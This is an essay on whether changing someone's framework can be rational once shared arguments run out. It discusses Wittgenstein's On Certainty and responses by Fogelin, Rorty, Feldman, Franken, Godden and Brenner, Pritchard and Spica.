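# Persuasion and Conversion Between Frameworks When Shared Arguments Run Out

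## What happens when shared arguments run out

People usually change each other's minds by appealing to something both sides already accept, such as a measurement, a witness or a rule of arithmetic. In some disagreements, the parties also disagree about which measurements and witnesses to trust. Philosophers have studied such disagreements in religion, ethics and the history of science, and they also arise over what demonstrations of artificial intelligence prove. The central question is whether anything can still change a person's mind once the shared arguments have run out, and whether such a change can be rational.

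Much of the modern discussion starts from notes that the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the last eighteen months of his life, which his literary executors later assembled as *On Certainty* (1969). The English philosopher G. E. Moore had claimed to know several common-sense propositions for certain, including that the earth existed long before his birth. Wittgenstein asked what kind of certainty this is, partly by imagining people who do not share it.

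In Section 92, Wittgenstein imagines a king who has heard all his life that the world began with him. He doubts that the king would have any good reason to question this, or that Moore, if they met, could prove his own belief to be the right one. Moore might still convert the king, "but it would be a conversion of a special kind", in which the king would come to look at the world differently. In the German text, which the Wittgenstein Project publishes online, Wittgenstein adds that a view's simplicity and symmetry sometimes convince people it is correct, in the sense that they bring people over to it, and the converts then say only that it must be so.

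In section 262 of *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein imagined a man who grew up in very unusual circumstances and was taught that the earth came into being fifty years ago. If others instructed him that it is far older, Wittgenstein wrote, they would be trying to give him their picture of the world through a kind of persuasion. His word was *Überredung*, which suggests talking someone round, whereas *Überzeugung* suggests convincing them. Perissinotto (2015), in *How Long Has the Earth Existed?*, points out that Wittgenstein contrasted persuasion with proof and justification and likened it to conversion.

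Wittgenstein wrote sections 608 to 612 of On Certainty on 23 April 1951, six days before he died. He asked whether it is wrong to let physics guide one's actions, and answered that this is just what people call having a good ground. He then imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. Anyone who calls them wrong, he suggested, is using one practice to fight another. He wrote that where two irreconcilable principles meet, each side declares the other a fool and a heretic. He would give the oracle's followers reasons, but reasons go only so far: "At the end of reasons comes persuasion." His example was missionaries converting natives.

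Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* (2025) consists of working notes and does not amount to a theory of persuasion. The 1969 editors called it a single sustained treatment of its topic, but P. M. S. Hacker, who edited and translated the 2025 edition, objects that it is a selection from notebooks in which remarks on certainty alternate with remarks on colour and the mind. Some of the notes also suggest a different view from the oracle passage. In section 286, Wittgenstein compared his own society's knowledge with that of people who believe in trips to the moon, and judged theirs far poorer. He evidently thought that a person could compare two systems and judge one worse.

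### Framework, bedrock and deep disagreement

The king's odd belief about the age of the earth is connected to his beliefs about old buildings and former reigns, and to whom he trusts to tell him about them. A framework, or worldview, is a connected set of beliefs, standards of evidence and practices by which a person judges particular claims. Wittgenstein called it a *Weltbild*, or "world-picture". He held that people inherit it as the background against which they tell true from false, rather than acquiring it by checking that it is correct. They can learn it as they can learn a game, by playing without anyone stating the rules. All testing of a hypothesis takes place within it.

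Wittgenstein also thought that frameworks change. He compared them to a riverbed, part rock and part sand, which shifts more slowly than the water running over it. One of his own examples supports this. In 1950 he treated it as certain that nobody could reach the moon, and he thought that believing otherwise was incompatible with the whole system of physics. Astronauts walked on the moon in 1969, the year his book appeared, and the engineers who sent them there relied on physics without overthrowing it. A belief that seems to be part of the framework can turn out to be open to ordinary evidence.

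Bedrock is the point at which a person has no further reason to give for a belief or practice and can only say that this is how they judge. For example, someone who has checked a long sum several times regards it as settled. If asked why they are entitled to stop checking, they can in the end answer only that this is how people calculate. Wittgenstein held that the chain of reasons ends in a way of acting, not in a first assumption. He added that the whole house almost carries its own foundation walls, meaning that the beliefs and practices around a basic conviction hold it in place. An opponent may therefore be able to loosen such a conviction without attacking it directly. Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, reports the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's point that people who believe the earth is flat may eventually revise that belief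 if their surrounding beliefs change gradually.

A deep disagreement is one in which the parties lack the shared beliefs or procedures they would need to settle it by argument. In an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, two friends agree on what percentage to tip at a restaurant but calculate different amounts, £6 and £4, and need only a calculator to settle the matter. The essay contrasts them with a young-earth creationist and a scientist, who disagree about the age of the earth and soon find that they also disagree about the origin of human beings, whether carbon dating is reliable and whether scientific institutions can be trusted.

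The philosopher Michael Lynch has given exact conditions for such a case, and Faulkner (2019), in *The nature and rationality of conversion*, adopts them:

- The parties share a goal, such as the truth about the earth's age.
- They rely on different principles, which recommend different methods, and those methods can yield incompatible answers.
- No further principle that both accept would decide between them.
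- Each side can justify its own principle only by arguing in a circle.

The absence of any deciding principle is the hardest of these to establish. A creationist and a geologist both do sums, read clocks and believe eyewitnesses, so they may share a principle that would settle their dispute even if they fail to find it in an evening's argument. Wee instead locates the trouble in the concept of evidence itself. Some vaccine sceptics take a child who first showed signs of autism soon after a jab as their model of evidence, so population statistics seem to them to be missing something. Yet sceptics and scientists still recognise each other as talking about evidence. Wee also notes that two people with no shared background could hardly be said to disagree. Real cases are therefore matters of degree, and shared arguments may run out at different points for different pairs of people.

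### What a persuader can do at bedrock

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change a mind by words, examples or displays. Wittgenstein uses this one word for everything that comes after reasons, although Moore could try quite different ways of changing the king's mind.

Moore could look for a reason that the king already accepts. If the king believes that his father reigned before him, Moore can ask what his father stood on. This gives the king an argument from his own premises, so the two men had not run out of shared arguments, even if it felt as though they had.

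Moore could also show the king something new by teaching him to count tree rings, walking him through ruins outside the city and having him compare the two. The king's old beliefs don't imply what he would find, and he could keep them by saying that the world began with the rings and ruins already in place. But he would now have two accounts of what he had seen, and Moore's would be much simpler. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether the appeal of the simpler account would give the king a reason to accept it or only incline him to.

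Or Moore could change the king's mind by means that would work whether or not the new doctrine was true, such as threats, flattery, exhaustion, or paying courtiers to repeat it. One can identify such means by asking whether they would have produced the opposite belief just as well.

The king's own upbringing fails that test, and so does much of everyone else's. Wittgenstein observed that children believe adults first and doubt later, and that they accept an enormous amount on authority before experience confirms or refutes some of it. But acquiring a belief this way does not mean one ought to drop it. Otherwise Moore, like the king, would have to give up most of his framework. Franken goes further in *Ueberreden und ueberzeugen*, arguing that nobody could give or accept reasons without first being persuaded by something other than argument.

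Missionaries argued, taught people to read and nursed the sick, and some arrived with soldiers, so their example doesn't help in telling these methods apart. Gomułka (2021), in *Wittgenstein's On certainty and rational argumentation*, asks whether violence and manipulation are the only options left when two systems of common sense conflict. He answers that persuasion can be a rational process, though he concedes that Wittgenstein would probably not have agreed.

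### Conversion

Conversion, in the wide sense, is a change of framework after which a person accepts judgments they could neither see to be true nor reason their way to before. In Faulkner's detailed account, a new framework N is "prospectively unintelligible" to a person at a given time if it yields some judgment *p* that the person, working within their old framework O at that time, can neither see to be true nor reason to. Every conversion has this feature. In addition, either the person did not choose the change, or O has become unintelligible from the standpoint of N, or both.

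Faulkner's model case, which has all three features, is Saul. In the Book of Acts, Saul was travelling to Damascus to arrest followers of Jesus when a light blinded him and a voice spoke. Soon afterwards he was preaching in Jesus's name. Saul may well have understood what the disciples claimed, but on Faulkner's reading he could not understand how anyone could believe it. He did not choose the light or the voice, and the man he became, Paul, shared none of his old cares. Paul could still describe Saul as a man blinded by sin, but Faulkner does not count this as understanding the old view, because Paul would be attributing massive error to Saul and appealing to no standard that Saul would have recognised.

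Plenty Coups changed more slowly. He was the last great chief of the Crow, a nation of nomadic hunters in North America, and Faulkner takes his story from the philosopher Jonathan Lear. For a Crow warrior, courage meant planting a stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat from it, or striking an enemy with the stick before defeating him. These acts lost their meaning when the Crow moved onto a reservation. Plenty Coups had dreamed of the chickadee, a bird that learns from others, and he came to think that courage meant listening and learning what the Crow must do to keep their land. On that basis he allied them with the United States government against the Sioux, their traditional enemy. A man trained from childhood in the old courage could not have reasoned his way to this new understanding of it. And once reservation life had taken hold, nobody could revive the shame that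 a warrior felt at passing up a chance to steal Sioux horses.

The two cases differ in a way that matters to whether each change was rational. Faulkner likens the cause of Saul's change to a blow on the head. Plenty Coups, by contrast, interpreted his dream in light of a real crisis and of facts about what would let his people survive.

Faulkner reserves the word "conversion" for cases with all three features and calls the rest "revolutions". These include scientific revolutions, because a new theory can usually explain why the old one succeeded. He also considers the objection that some future piece of evidence might always lead a person from O to *p*, so that nothing would ever count as a conversion. He replies that, at least for changes like those in science, a route may exist that the person cannot yet find. The conversion then makes the person aware of reasons that were there all along,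 as a diagram does in mathematics. The definition therefore says only that the convert could not have reasoned to the new judgment from their earlier position, and leaves open whether good reasons led there.

### Three questions and four answers

Discussions of these cases often conflate three questions. The first is what causes people to move from one framework to another, which psychologists and historians can study without taking sides. The second is whether the convert is rational to change frameworks, and the third is whether the persuader acts rightly.

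Whether the king reasons well and whether Moore treats him well are separate questions. Suppose Moore forges an ancient chronicle, and the king examines it carefully by standards he already holds and concludes that the earth is old. The king has reasoned well and reached a true belief, but Moore has wronged him. Or suppose Moore honestly shows him the ruins, and the king changes his mind only because a famous visitor's attention flatters him. Moore has done nothing wrong, but the king's new belief is not based on the ruins. Gomułka confuses the two questions when he says that non-rational influence can only be a kind of violence. A good night's sleep may soften a stubborn opponent, and it is neither an argument nor violence. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine warns of a worse mistake, in which people who find that reasons have failed feel entitled to use propaganda or brainwashing. Having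 no rational means left would not make any other means permissible.

There are four competing views on whether a convert can be rational. The American philosopher Robert Fogelin, drawing on the oracle passage, held that argument requires a shared background, and that without one only non-rational persuasion is left. Others reply that showing people new things, and setting two views side by side, can persuade them rationally even without an argument from shared premises. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought that scientists who change theories respond to values they all share, such as accuracy and simplicity, but that no rule ranks these values when they conflict. The fourth view is that a person must learn the rival framework from inside before they can judge it. Wittgenstein came close to this in section 206, where he imagined responding to a request for reasons by saying that he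 had none to give, but that the other person would come to agree if they learned more.

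## The view that persuasion beyond shared reasons is not rational

Philosophers who discuss deep disagreement still usually start from Robert Fogelin's *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985). Fogelin aimed it at the "informal logic" movement, whose teachers replaced formal proofs in college courses with everyday arguments about subjects such as abortion. He thought that works in this field sometimes gave the impression that clear thinking could settle any such dispute, and he argued that it could not settle all of them.

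### Fogelin's argument

Fogelin begins with a domestic quarrel in which a man explains his route by saying he wants to pick up the fish last, and someone replies that he should leave the supermarket until last because the ice cream will melt. These remarks work as reasons only because both people know the local roads and prefer fresh fish to rotten fish, though neither says so. People also need shared ways of settling questions. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up, and Fogelin thinks arguing with someone who won't accept the record book is a waste of time.

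Even complaints about bad arguers depend on this background. To call a man pig-headed is to say that he is resisting reasons that ought to compel him, given what he already accepts. Fogelin's argument can be set out in six steps:

1. To argue is to offer grounds that the other person ought to find compelling, and grounds compel people only in combination with other things they accept.
2. Arguing therefore requires shared beliefs and preferences, and shared procedures for resolving disagreements.
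3. A deep disagreement comes from a clash between framework propositions, the underlying principles within which each side argues, so the parties lack this background.
4. To the extent that they lack it, argument between them is impossible, and not merely unsuccessful.
5. They have no other rational procedure for resolving the disagreement.
6. Deep disagreements therefore have no rational resolution, and only persuasion is left.

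Fogelin offers no separate defence of the fifth step. Dale Turner and Larry Wright, in *Revisiting Deep Disagreement* (2005), distinguish his modest claim that argument cannot resolve some disputes from his more radical claim that no rational means can resolve them. The first four steps support only the modest claim.

Fogelin uses abortion to argue that the two sides cannot get round the fourth step by stating their framework propositions and arguing about them directly. They can agree about when a fetus has a heartbeat, and even that human life is sacred, and still disagree about whether a fetus is a person. If one side says that a soul enters the fertilised egg and the other asks why anyone should believe it, the answer brings in revelation, tradition, faith and a way of living, which support one another. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees that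 some disputes cannot be resolved rationally, but thinks that a clash over a single proposition can be enough to make them so.

Fogelin's other main example is affirmative action quotas. Opponents say quotas are unfair to individuals, because some of the people who benefit never suffered from prejudice and some of the people they disadvantage never gained from it. Defenders answer that one group directed the prejudice against another, so the wronged group has a claim as a group. Both sides could accept the same history and statistics. They differ over whether groups can have moral claims, and Fogelin sees no way to settle the question.

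The quota example is weaker than Fogelin suggests. In a note, he reports that everyone he has met sees some force in the argument from individual rights, though many see little in the argument from group rights. If so, the two sides share at least one relevant standard. Wee also thinks that most people's idea of fairness allows for both equality of opportunity and equality of outcome. The dispute may then be about how to weigh values that both sides hold, which is difficult but does not show that they lack common ground. Fogelin's argument applies much better to Wittgenstein's people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist.

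Fogelin grants that deep disagreements need not be common, and that argument fails only to the extent that shared background is missing. A man who thinks conserving natural resources is impious, because the Second Coming is near, may still give sound advice on short-term leases. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, suggests reading Fogelin as making the practical claim that argument gets harder as people share less, and in some cases becomes impossible in practice. The parties must then work out whether argument is hard or practically impossible in their case, a problem Adams (2005) takes up in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*. If Moore gave up on the king too early, he would miss arguments that might still work, such as asking what the king's father had stood on.

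### Combat and the missionaries

Fogelin credits his thesis to Wittgenstein and quotes the oracle passage from *On Certainty* in full. The passage's wording supports him, since Wittgenstein speaks of "combating" the oracle's followers, which suggests attacking their practice from outside rather than showing them a mistake by their own standards. Wittgenstein also uses missionaries as an example of what happens after reasons run out. Buckhalter (2013), in *Communication and Conversion in Wittgenstein's 'On Certainty'*, also counts an emphasis on non-rational persuasion and conversion among the main ideas of *On Certainty*.

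Franken (2015), in *Überreden und Überzeugen*, explains why neither side could win such a fight with reasons. He compares giving reasons to a debating game that Aristotle described, in which one player questions and the other answers. The questioner wins only if the answerer contradicts himself or denies something that follows from his own thesis. The questioner can use his own beliefs only if the answerer grants them. Similarly, a physicist can't use reasons to defeat people who follow an oracle consistently. Franken also cites section 238, where Wittgenstein says he would have to leave it at that if someone contradicted his fundamental attitudes.

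The comparison with the Greek game also suggests a limit to this reading, because people who follow an oracle can contradict themselves too. If the oracle forecasts rain and they can see that the day is dry, a physicist can ask them about the mismatch without relying on physics. They may have an explanation, but both sides can discuss whether it fits the followers' other beliefs.

### Rorty on changing vocabularies

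The philosopher Richard Rorty took a similar view of how whole cultures change their vocabularies in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989). A vocabulary, for Rorty, is the set of words and questions that people use to describe the world and themselves, such as that of Galilean mechanics or Romantic poetry. In a passage that the philosopher Wolfgang Welsch quotes, Rorty says that Europe's adoption of such vocabularies "was no more an act of will than it was a result of argument". He says Europeans gradually got out of the habit of using some words and into the habit of using others.

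On Rorty's account, innovators bring this about by redescribing many familiar things in new terms until other people start to find the new terms more useful or interesting than the old ones. Rorty used this method himself. Welsch reports that he offered no arguments against the vocabulary he wanted to replace, and instead tried to make his own look attractive. He preferred to invite people to drop questions that seem to lead nowhere and try new ones.

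Rorty avoided arguing for a new vocabulary because any such argument has to be made in some vocabulary. In the old one, the new claims tend to look confused or irrelevant, while an argument in the new one assumes what it is supposed to establish. Rorty held that there is no neutral third vocabulary in which to compare them.

Critics may say that people who change their vocabulary without argument are being irrational. Rorty thought this charge made no sense, because a fault must violate some standard and he didn't think a suitable one existed here. One possible standard is accuracy, meaning that a good vocabulary should mirror the world, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* describes the idea of knowledge as a mental mirror of the world as the principal target of his earlier work. Another is the rules of the old vocabulary, but people are giving those up. Rorty concluded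 that people can be rational or irrational within a vocabulary, and that neither word applies to the move from one to another.

Rorty's defence depends on his rejection of accuracy as a standard. Someone who thinks Galileo's mechanics describes falling bodies more accurately than Aristotle's will say that Europeans had a good reason to adopt it, whether or not they noticed it at the time. Rorty's account also leaves some room for reasons before the change. In *Nuisance Value*, the psychoanalyst Adam Phillips stresses that, on this account, an old vocabulary has to start to feel like a nuisance before anything new can happen. People who feel this way have a reason to look for another vocabulary, though not yet a reason to choose any particular one.

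### What the view implies

On this view, converts have no reason to convert by the standards they hold beforehand. They may have excellent reasons afterwards, but they recognise them as reasons only because they have converted. The change is non-rational rather than irrational. Someone who adds incorrectly breaks a rule they accept, whereas a convert has no rule to break once shared reasons run out.

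Even if persuasion beyond shared reasons is not rational, the new framework can still be true. If Moore persuades the king without shared reasons, the earth is still far older than the king. The view implies only that neither man can prove to the other which framework is better, not that the two are equally good.

The view also doesn't permit people to persuade by any means they like. Fogelin asks why people shouldn't use persuasion from the start if they may have to fall back on it in the end. He answers that anyone who argues is claiming to rely on ground that both sides accept, and others can hold them responsible for this claim. That protects people only while such ground exists. Fogelin says little about what should protect them afterwards, so any rule against threats or lies has to come from ethics. But his answer does suggest that it is dishonest to keep saying "this proves it" when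 the speaker knows that the other person accepts none of the premises.

Rorty judged methods of persuasion on moral grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty (1931—2007)* reports that he preferred tolerant conversation to philosophical debate and hoped attention to pain and humiliation would move people to solidarity. He also recognised that redescribing people can humiliate them, since most want to be taken on their own terms.

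### Feldman's objection: both sides can suspend judgment

Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), argues that Fogelin gives too little attention to suspending judgment as a way of ending a disagreement. Two people who disagree about a proposition might both come to believe it or both come to deny it, but they might also both suspend judgment. Feldman says this would resolve their disagreement, though not the issue itself. Lugg had briefly mentioned this possibility in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* (1986), and Feldman builds his case on it.

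He also defines a disagreement as rationally resolvable if someone could offer arguments and evidence that ought to end it, whether or not they actually would. A rational resolution can therefore be available to people too stubborn to accept it, and two people who agree because one of them gives in too easily have not reached one.

Feldman gives the example of two fans who disagree about who won the 1955 World Series. One finds his answer in a trusted encyclopedia, and the other finds a different answer in an equally good source. Until they learn more, both should suspend judgment, regardless of which source they read first or what they have bet on the result. Feldman thinks the same applies to the proposition that groups have moral standing. A person's overall evidence supports it, counts against it or is neutral, and the person should believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgment accordingly.

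He gives two objections to the reply that framework propositions lie beyond rational assessment. First, arguments do change people's minds about group rights, and he sees no reason to call all such changes non-rational. Second, if every attitude to a framework proposition were equally legitimate, nobody would be justified in thinking their own attitude correct, so everyone should suspend judgment after all.

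Henderson replies that Feldman has made resolution too easy. If two people who disagree about abortion both suspend judgment, they now agree only that the disputed claim is either true or false, which they could have agreed on before exchanging any arguments. On her reading, Fogelin was asking whether argument can give the two sides more common ground on the matter itself, which is closer to what Feldman calls resolving the issue. Feldman anticipates this objection and answers that people make a kind of progress when they find that their view lacks support. That is true, but they still have to decide how to vote on policies such as quotas.

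The World Series example also depends on the two fans trusting both sources equally. The physicist doesn't regard the oracle as an equally good source, and the oracle's followers may think the same of the physicist, so neither side has to see the evidence as balanced. Ranalli (2020), in *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview*, notes that many Wittgensteinians think fundamental principles are not open to this kind of evaluation. They would say that when Feldman asks people to suspend judgment about such principles, he assumes the principles can be evaluated this way, which they deny.

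The objection has a more basic limit, which is that suspending judgment does not amount to conversion. Feldman may show that a reasonable person could let go of an old framework when the evidence is balanced, but a convert also adopts a new one. Saul, for example, came to believe in Jesus rather than becoming neutral about him.

### Franken's objection: reason-giving depends on training

Franken agrees that reasons run out between the physicist and the oracle's followers, but he denies that this makes persuasion a corruption of reason. He uses *Überredung* (persuasion) for any change of belief or behaviour that happens outside the practice of argument, and he tries to show that argument depends on such changes.

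Franken asks what justifies the belief that water boils at 100 °C. A woman might test it by heating some water and reading a thermometer. If she doubts the thermometer, she can try a second one. But if the two agree, both may be faulty, and if they differ, she can't tell which is right. She can experiment only because she takes a great deal for granted, and Franken argues that she didn't learn to do so from arguments.

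Children learn what a violet is by repeating "That is a violet" after an adult. To accept a claim because of an argument, Franken says, a person must be able to reject it and have criteria for doing so. A small child gains both only through training. People learn to give and accept reasons through the same kind of training, so they can convince one another by argument only because others first trained them without it. Adults still learn this way when they take up sports or foreign languages. Franken concludes that persuasion without argument is the normal case and that convincing by argument is a special case.

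This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a belief is defective merely because no argument produced it, but it doesn't show that persuading an adult is like teaching a child. The child has no standards for the training to override, whereas the oracle's followers do, and Franken expects them to use these standards to defend themselves. He thinks they will usually give way eventually, partly because constant resistance takes so much attention and effort. But people who give way because they are tired have stopped using an ability to reason that they already had, whereas the child has gained one.

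Franken also uses "manipulation" so broadly that even convincing someone with reasons counts as manipulating what they learned earlier. The word therefore doesn't distinguish a physics lesson from an advertisement, and anyone who wants to say that one treats people better than the other needs a further distinction.

Franken does deny that persuasion is a suitable tool for gaining political power. He argues that when someone disturbs a person's practices and beliefs, these settle into a new arrangement that the persuader can't control. This is a reason to expect persuasion to have unintended results, but it doesn't show whether persuasion would be wrong if it worked. The argument also fits poorly with Franken's remark that advertisers succeed because people don't see the reasons for what they do.

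## The view that showing and comparing can persuade rationally

Wittgenstein wrote that persuasion comes at the end of reasons, but he didn't explain what it consists of. Aikin and Talisse, in *Deep Disagreements*, ask what he meant and how his example of the missionaries is supposed to help. Some philosophers answer that a persuader can still show people new cases and compare them with familiar ones. People who change their minds in response may be reasoning well, even without an argument from premises they already held.

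Godden and Brenner defend this view in detail in *Wittgenstein and the Logic of Deep Disagreement* (2010). They agree with Fogelin that ordinary argument can't settle a deep disagreement, and Henderson lists their paper among those that share Fogelin's pessimism. But they deny that this leaves only non-rational persuasion.

### Disagreeing about a measure

Two people who disagree about the length of a table can measure it again. This may not work if they disagree about which of two cities is larger, because one may be counting inhabitants and the other square kilometres, and both may have their figures right. If they need a single answer, they have to choose which measure to use, and they can't make that choice by taking more measurements.

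Godden and Brenner, following Hacker, compare deep disagreements to disputes about measures. People in an ordinary disagreement apply the same concept and get different results, while people in a deep one differ over the concept itself, including what counts as evidence that it applies. They ask, for example, whether a mobile is a kind of sculpture. In their view, someone who refuses to call it one may be rigid or unimaginative but isn't mistaken.

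Godden and Brenner think the two sides must use the disputed word in partly similar ways, or they would just mean different things by it. For instance, they may agree about what would follow from a claim but disagree about what would support it.

Godden and Brenner use this account to answer Feldman's claim that people can assess framework propositions by their evidence. They reply that nothing counts as evidence either way until people have settled how to use a concept in a new kind of case. This is plausible for mobiles but much less so for the king who thinks the world began with him, because the earth's age doesn't depend on how anyone decides to use a word.

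They call the alternative to ordinary argument "rational persuasion", meaning speech that persuades someone to accept a new concept. Like the training Franken describes, it prepares a person to give and assess a new kind of reason, but an adult can also weigh analogies for and against the new practice.

### The pupil who thought that 3 × 0 is 3

Their clearest example is a story from Wittgenstein's 1939 lectures about the philosopher John Wisdom. As a boy, Wisdom thought it more logical to say that 3 × 0 is 3. His tutor changed his mind with a descending series:

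- 3 × 3 is three threes, or 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.
- 3 × 2 is two threes, or 3 + 3 = 6.
- 3 × 1 is one three, or 3.
- So, by analogy, 3 × 0 is zero threes, or 0.

The first three lines follow from the idea that multiplying is repeated addition, which the boy already accepted. They don't prove the fourth, because repeated addition means adding up some threes, and in the last case he has none to add. The results fall by three each time, from 9 to 6 to 3, which makes 0 the natural next step, but a rule could also produce 9, 6, 3 and then 3 again. By looking at the series, he can come to treat "no threes" as one more case of the same kind, with a total of 0.

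The boy also argued that multiplying by nothing is the same as not multiplying, and that a 3 nobody multiplies is still 3. Godden and Brenner call this "not a bad argument, abstractly considered", and similar reasoning works elsewhere. Adding nothing to 3 leaves 3, and so does doubling it zero times. But the boy misreads the 0 as the number of times he multiplies. In 3 × 2, the 2 is the number of threes to take, not the number of times to multiply. Once the tutor has written out the series, the boy can see that the second number has this meaning in every line, and that his own answer would change its meaning in the last one. This gives him a reason to prefer 0, though not a proof.

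The tutor could have pressed the boy further with the rule for multiplying a sum, though Godden and Brenner don't discuss this. If the rule holds for zero, then 3 × (1 + 0) equals 3 × 1 plus 3 × 0. The left side is 3, and so is 3 × 1, so 3 × 0 has to be 0. On the boy's answer, 3 would equal 6. But he learned the rule from other numbers, so he could reply that zero is an exception. He would then have to remember a special case whenever zero came up, and he would gain nothing from it. A pupil who accepts 0 because he sees this has responded to a good reason.

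If the boy already believed that the rules of arithmetic hold for every number, including zero, the tutor could have proved the answer from shared premises, and their disagreement wasn't deep. If the boy had no view about zero, the example supports Godden and Brenner better. Even then, the tutor was introducing him to a practice that others had settled long before. Godden and Brenner say that the tutor didn't use his authority to intimidate the boy, but add that the boy's elders might have judged him unteachable if he had persisted. Two adults with rival frameworks are not usually in this position.

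### Irrational numbers

Godden and Brenner's second mathematical example comes closer to a dispute between equals. The Pythagoreans, a Greek brotherhood, recognised only whole numbers and fractions as numbers. Then a member pointed out that if the two short sides of a right-angled triangle are each 1 unit long, no such number gives the length of the longest side, which we now call the square root of 2.

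A short argument shows that no fraction equals the square root of 2. Suppose that *a*/*b*, in its lowest terms, did. Then *a*² = 2*b*², so *a* is even and equals 2*c* for some whole number *c*. This gives *b*² = 2*c*², so *b* is even as well. But *a* and *b* can't both be even if *a*/*b* is in its lowest terms, so there is no such fraction.

A Pythagorean could accept every step of the proof and still say that the square root of 2 isn't a number, concluding that some lengths have no number. Someone trying to persuade him could point out that it behaves like a number in many ways. It is more than 1.4 and less than 1.5, it can be added to other numbers, and it gives 2 when multiplied by itself. He could answer that nobody can reach it by counting or write it as a ratio of whole numbers. Godden and Brenner suggest that the two sides would weigh these likenesses and differences in light of what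 people use numbers for, mainly measurement and calculation. If the Pythagorean wants a number for every length he can draw, he has a good reason to extend the concept.

Godden and Brenner reconstructed this quarrel themselves and present it as something one might imagine. It shows how such a change could be rational, but it is not evidence of what moved the Pythagoreans.

### The preacher's appeal to conscience

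Godden and Brenner also try to include some religious conversions, which are harder to defend. They start from a note of about 1947 in which Wittgenstein compared religious belief to a passionate commitment to a system of reference. In his account, a teacher of religion would describe that system and also appeal to the pupil's conscience. He likened this to showing the pupil that his situation is hopeless and then showing him a means of rescue, until he runs to it and grasps it of his own accord.

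Godden and Brenner say that the preacher relies on a moral sense his hearers already have. He tries to make them aware of sin and then offers his message as the way out, which he can do without bribes, conditioning or sophistry. Godden and Brenner admit that his reasons are more like motives than evidence. They say that such a conversion isn't rational in the way that science is, but that it needn't deserve rebuke.

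Gomułka's view of moral argument gives this some support. He thinks people can come to doubt their basic certainties because their own emotional and behavioural reactions create tensions. If a man feels ashamed of something his moral code permits, a preacher can point to a conflict that already existed.

But a skilled preacher can make a contented man feel guilty and then offer him relief, whereas the tutor couldn't make the boy need an answer of 0. Preachers of incompatible faiths can do this equally well. Even if the guilt is genuine, it shows at most that the man needs help, which several religions offer.

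Godden and Brenner's discussion of the French philosopher Simone Weil has a similar gap. Weil argued that she could rise only by attending to something better than herself, and that anything that really raised her must be real. Godden and Brenner take her to be explaining what it would mean to believe in such a divine reality, rather than proving that it exists. That may make her belief easier to understand, but a person can understand a concept and still doubt that anything fits it.

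### Pritchard's side-on route

In *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, Pritchard (2021) offers a slower method that relies on ordinary argument. He starts from Wittgenstein's comparison of basic certainties to hinges, which must stay in place for a door to turn. Pritchard's "hinge commitments" include people's certainty that they have hands or are speaking their native language. People don't hold these commitments for reasons, and he thinks it would be fruitless to argue against them directly.

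Hinge commitments can still change indirectly. Pritchard thinks that all our hinge commitments express one general conviction, that we aren't radically and fundamentally wrong. This conviction, which he calls the "über hinge commitment", never changes, but the particular certainties it produces depend on what else a person believes. For example, people are normally certain that they have hands, but someone who wakes in hospital after a serious car accident may have to look to find out, because of what he believes about the accident.

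Moore could take this route with the king by talking about tree rings, how long rivers take to cut their banks, or who built the palace, rather than about the beginning of the world. Each new belief would rest on evidence that the king recognised, and none would refute his doctrine outright. But if he accepted enough of them, he would find it hard to believe both that he was broadly right about the world and that it began with him.

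Pritchard argues that rivals always have some shared beliefs to draw on, because people who shared too few couldn't understand each other. Hitchcock, in *Deep disagreement as intellectual colonialism*, likewise holds that people who disagree always have a basis for rational discussion. Pritchard adds that the method may also shift the persuader's own commitments. He expects any change to be slow, and he grants that some people are too attached to their worldview ever to change it.

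Pritchard's argument shows that two people in a dispute share some beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs bear on their dispute. A creationist and a geologist can agree about the price of bread and the rules of chess without getting any closer to agreement on the age of the earth.

Wee objects that Pritchard treats rivals as people who believe different things but reason in much the same way. He cites the philosopher McIntyre, who talked with flat-earthers. They relied heavily on what they could observe for themselves, sometimes with simple tools, and McIntyre concluded that they weren't reasoning about evidence scientifically. Facts about eclipses or satellite navigation may not change their wider beliefs, because they don't accept the sources of those facts as evidence.

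Other disagreements may persist even when the parties agree on every ordinary fact. In *Lectures on Religious Belief and the epistemology of disagreements*, Lavorerio argues that some of the religious disagreements Wittgenstein discussed are about pictures rather than hinges. One of Wittgenstein's examples is a man who thinks of illness as a punishment. He may agree with his doctor about the infection and its treatment and still ask what he has done to deserve it, and more medical knowledge needn't change that question.

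Pritchard's account also leaves it unclear why the last step is rational. The king has reasons for his new beliefs about trees and rivers, but on this account he doesn't hold his basic certainties for reasons, either before or after they change. Pritchard can reply that the new certainty fits what the king now believes and the old one doesn't. This is reasonable, but this kind of fit is close to the simplicity and symmetry that Wittgenstein mentioned, so Pritchard too needs to explain why it should count in a view's favour.

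### Making differences visible

Spica's *Persuading to See Differences* (*Religions*, 2025) gives persuasion a more modest aim, which is to make a different world-picture visible to someone so that ideas he found absurd begin to make sense. He also learns that his opponents acquired their deepest beliefs much as he did, without first reasoning their way to them. This may make him more tolerant, and over time he may revise some of his commitments. Conversion is a possible later stage, in which he adopts the other world-picture as his own.

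Spica illustrates the order of these stages with Perissinotto's description of a missionary. The missionary lives among people, treats their sicknesses and helps them through famine. Eventually they may start to pray with him and ask about the god he is thanking. Perissinotto argues that people come to see their old beliefs as false as part of converting, not because someone proved them false beforehand.

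Spica's distinction is useful because people often need to understand a rival view before they can judge it. The distinction fits Wittgenstein's text less well, because the persuaders he imagined were trying to give the other man their picture of the world, not just show him that they had one.

Spica also offers less support than Godden and Brenner do for the claim that showing can rationally change someone's framework. He calls persuasion non-argumentative and says that no standard outside the world-pictures can show which is truer. Yet he expects a persuaded person to see that the other world-picture is valid. Learning how other people acquired their beliefs doesn't show that their world-picture is valid. Moore can learn how the king came to his beliefs, and so see that he isn't stupid, without finding any reason to accept the king's doctrine.

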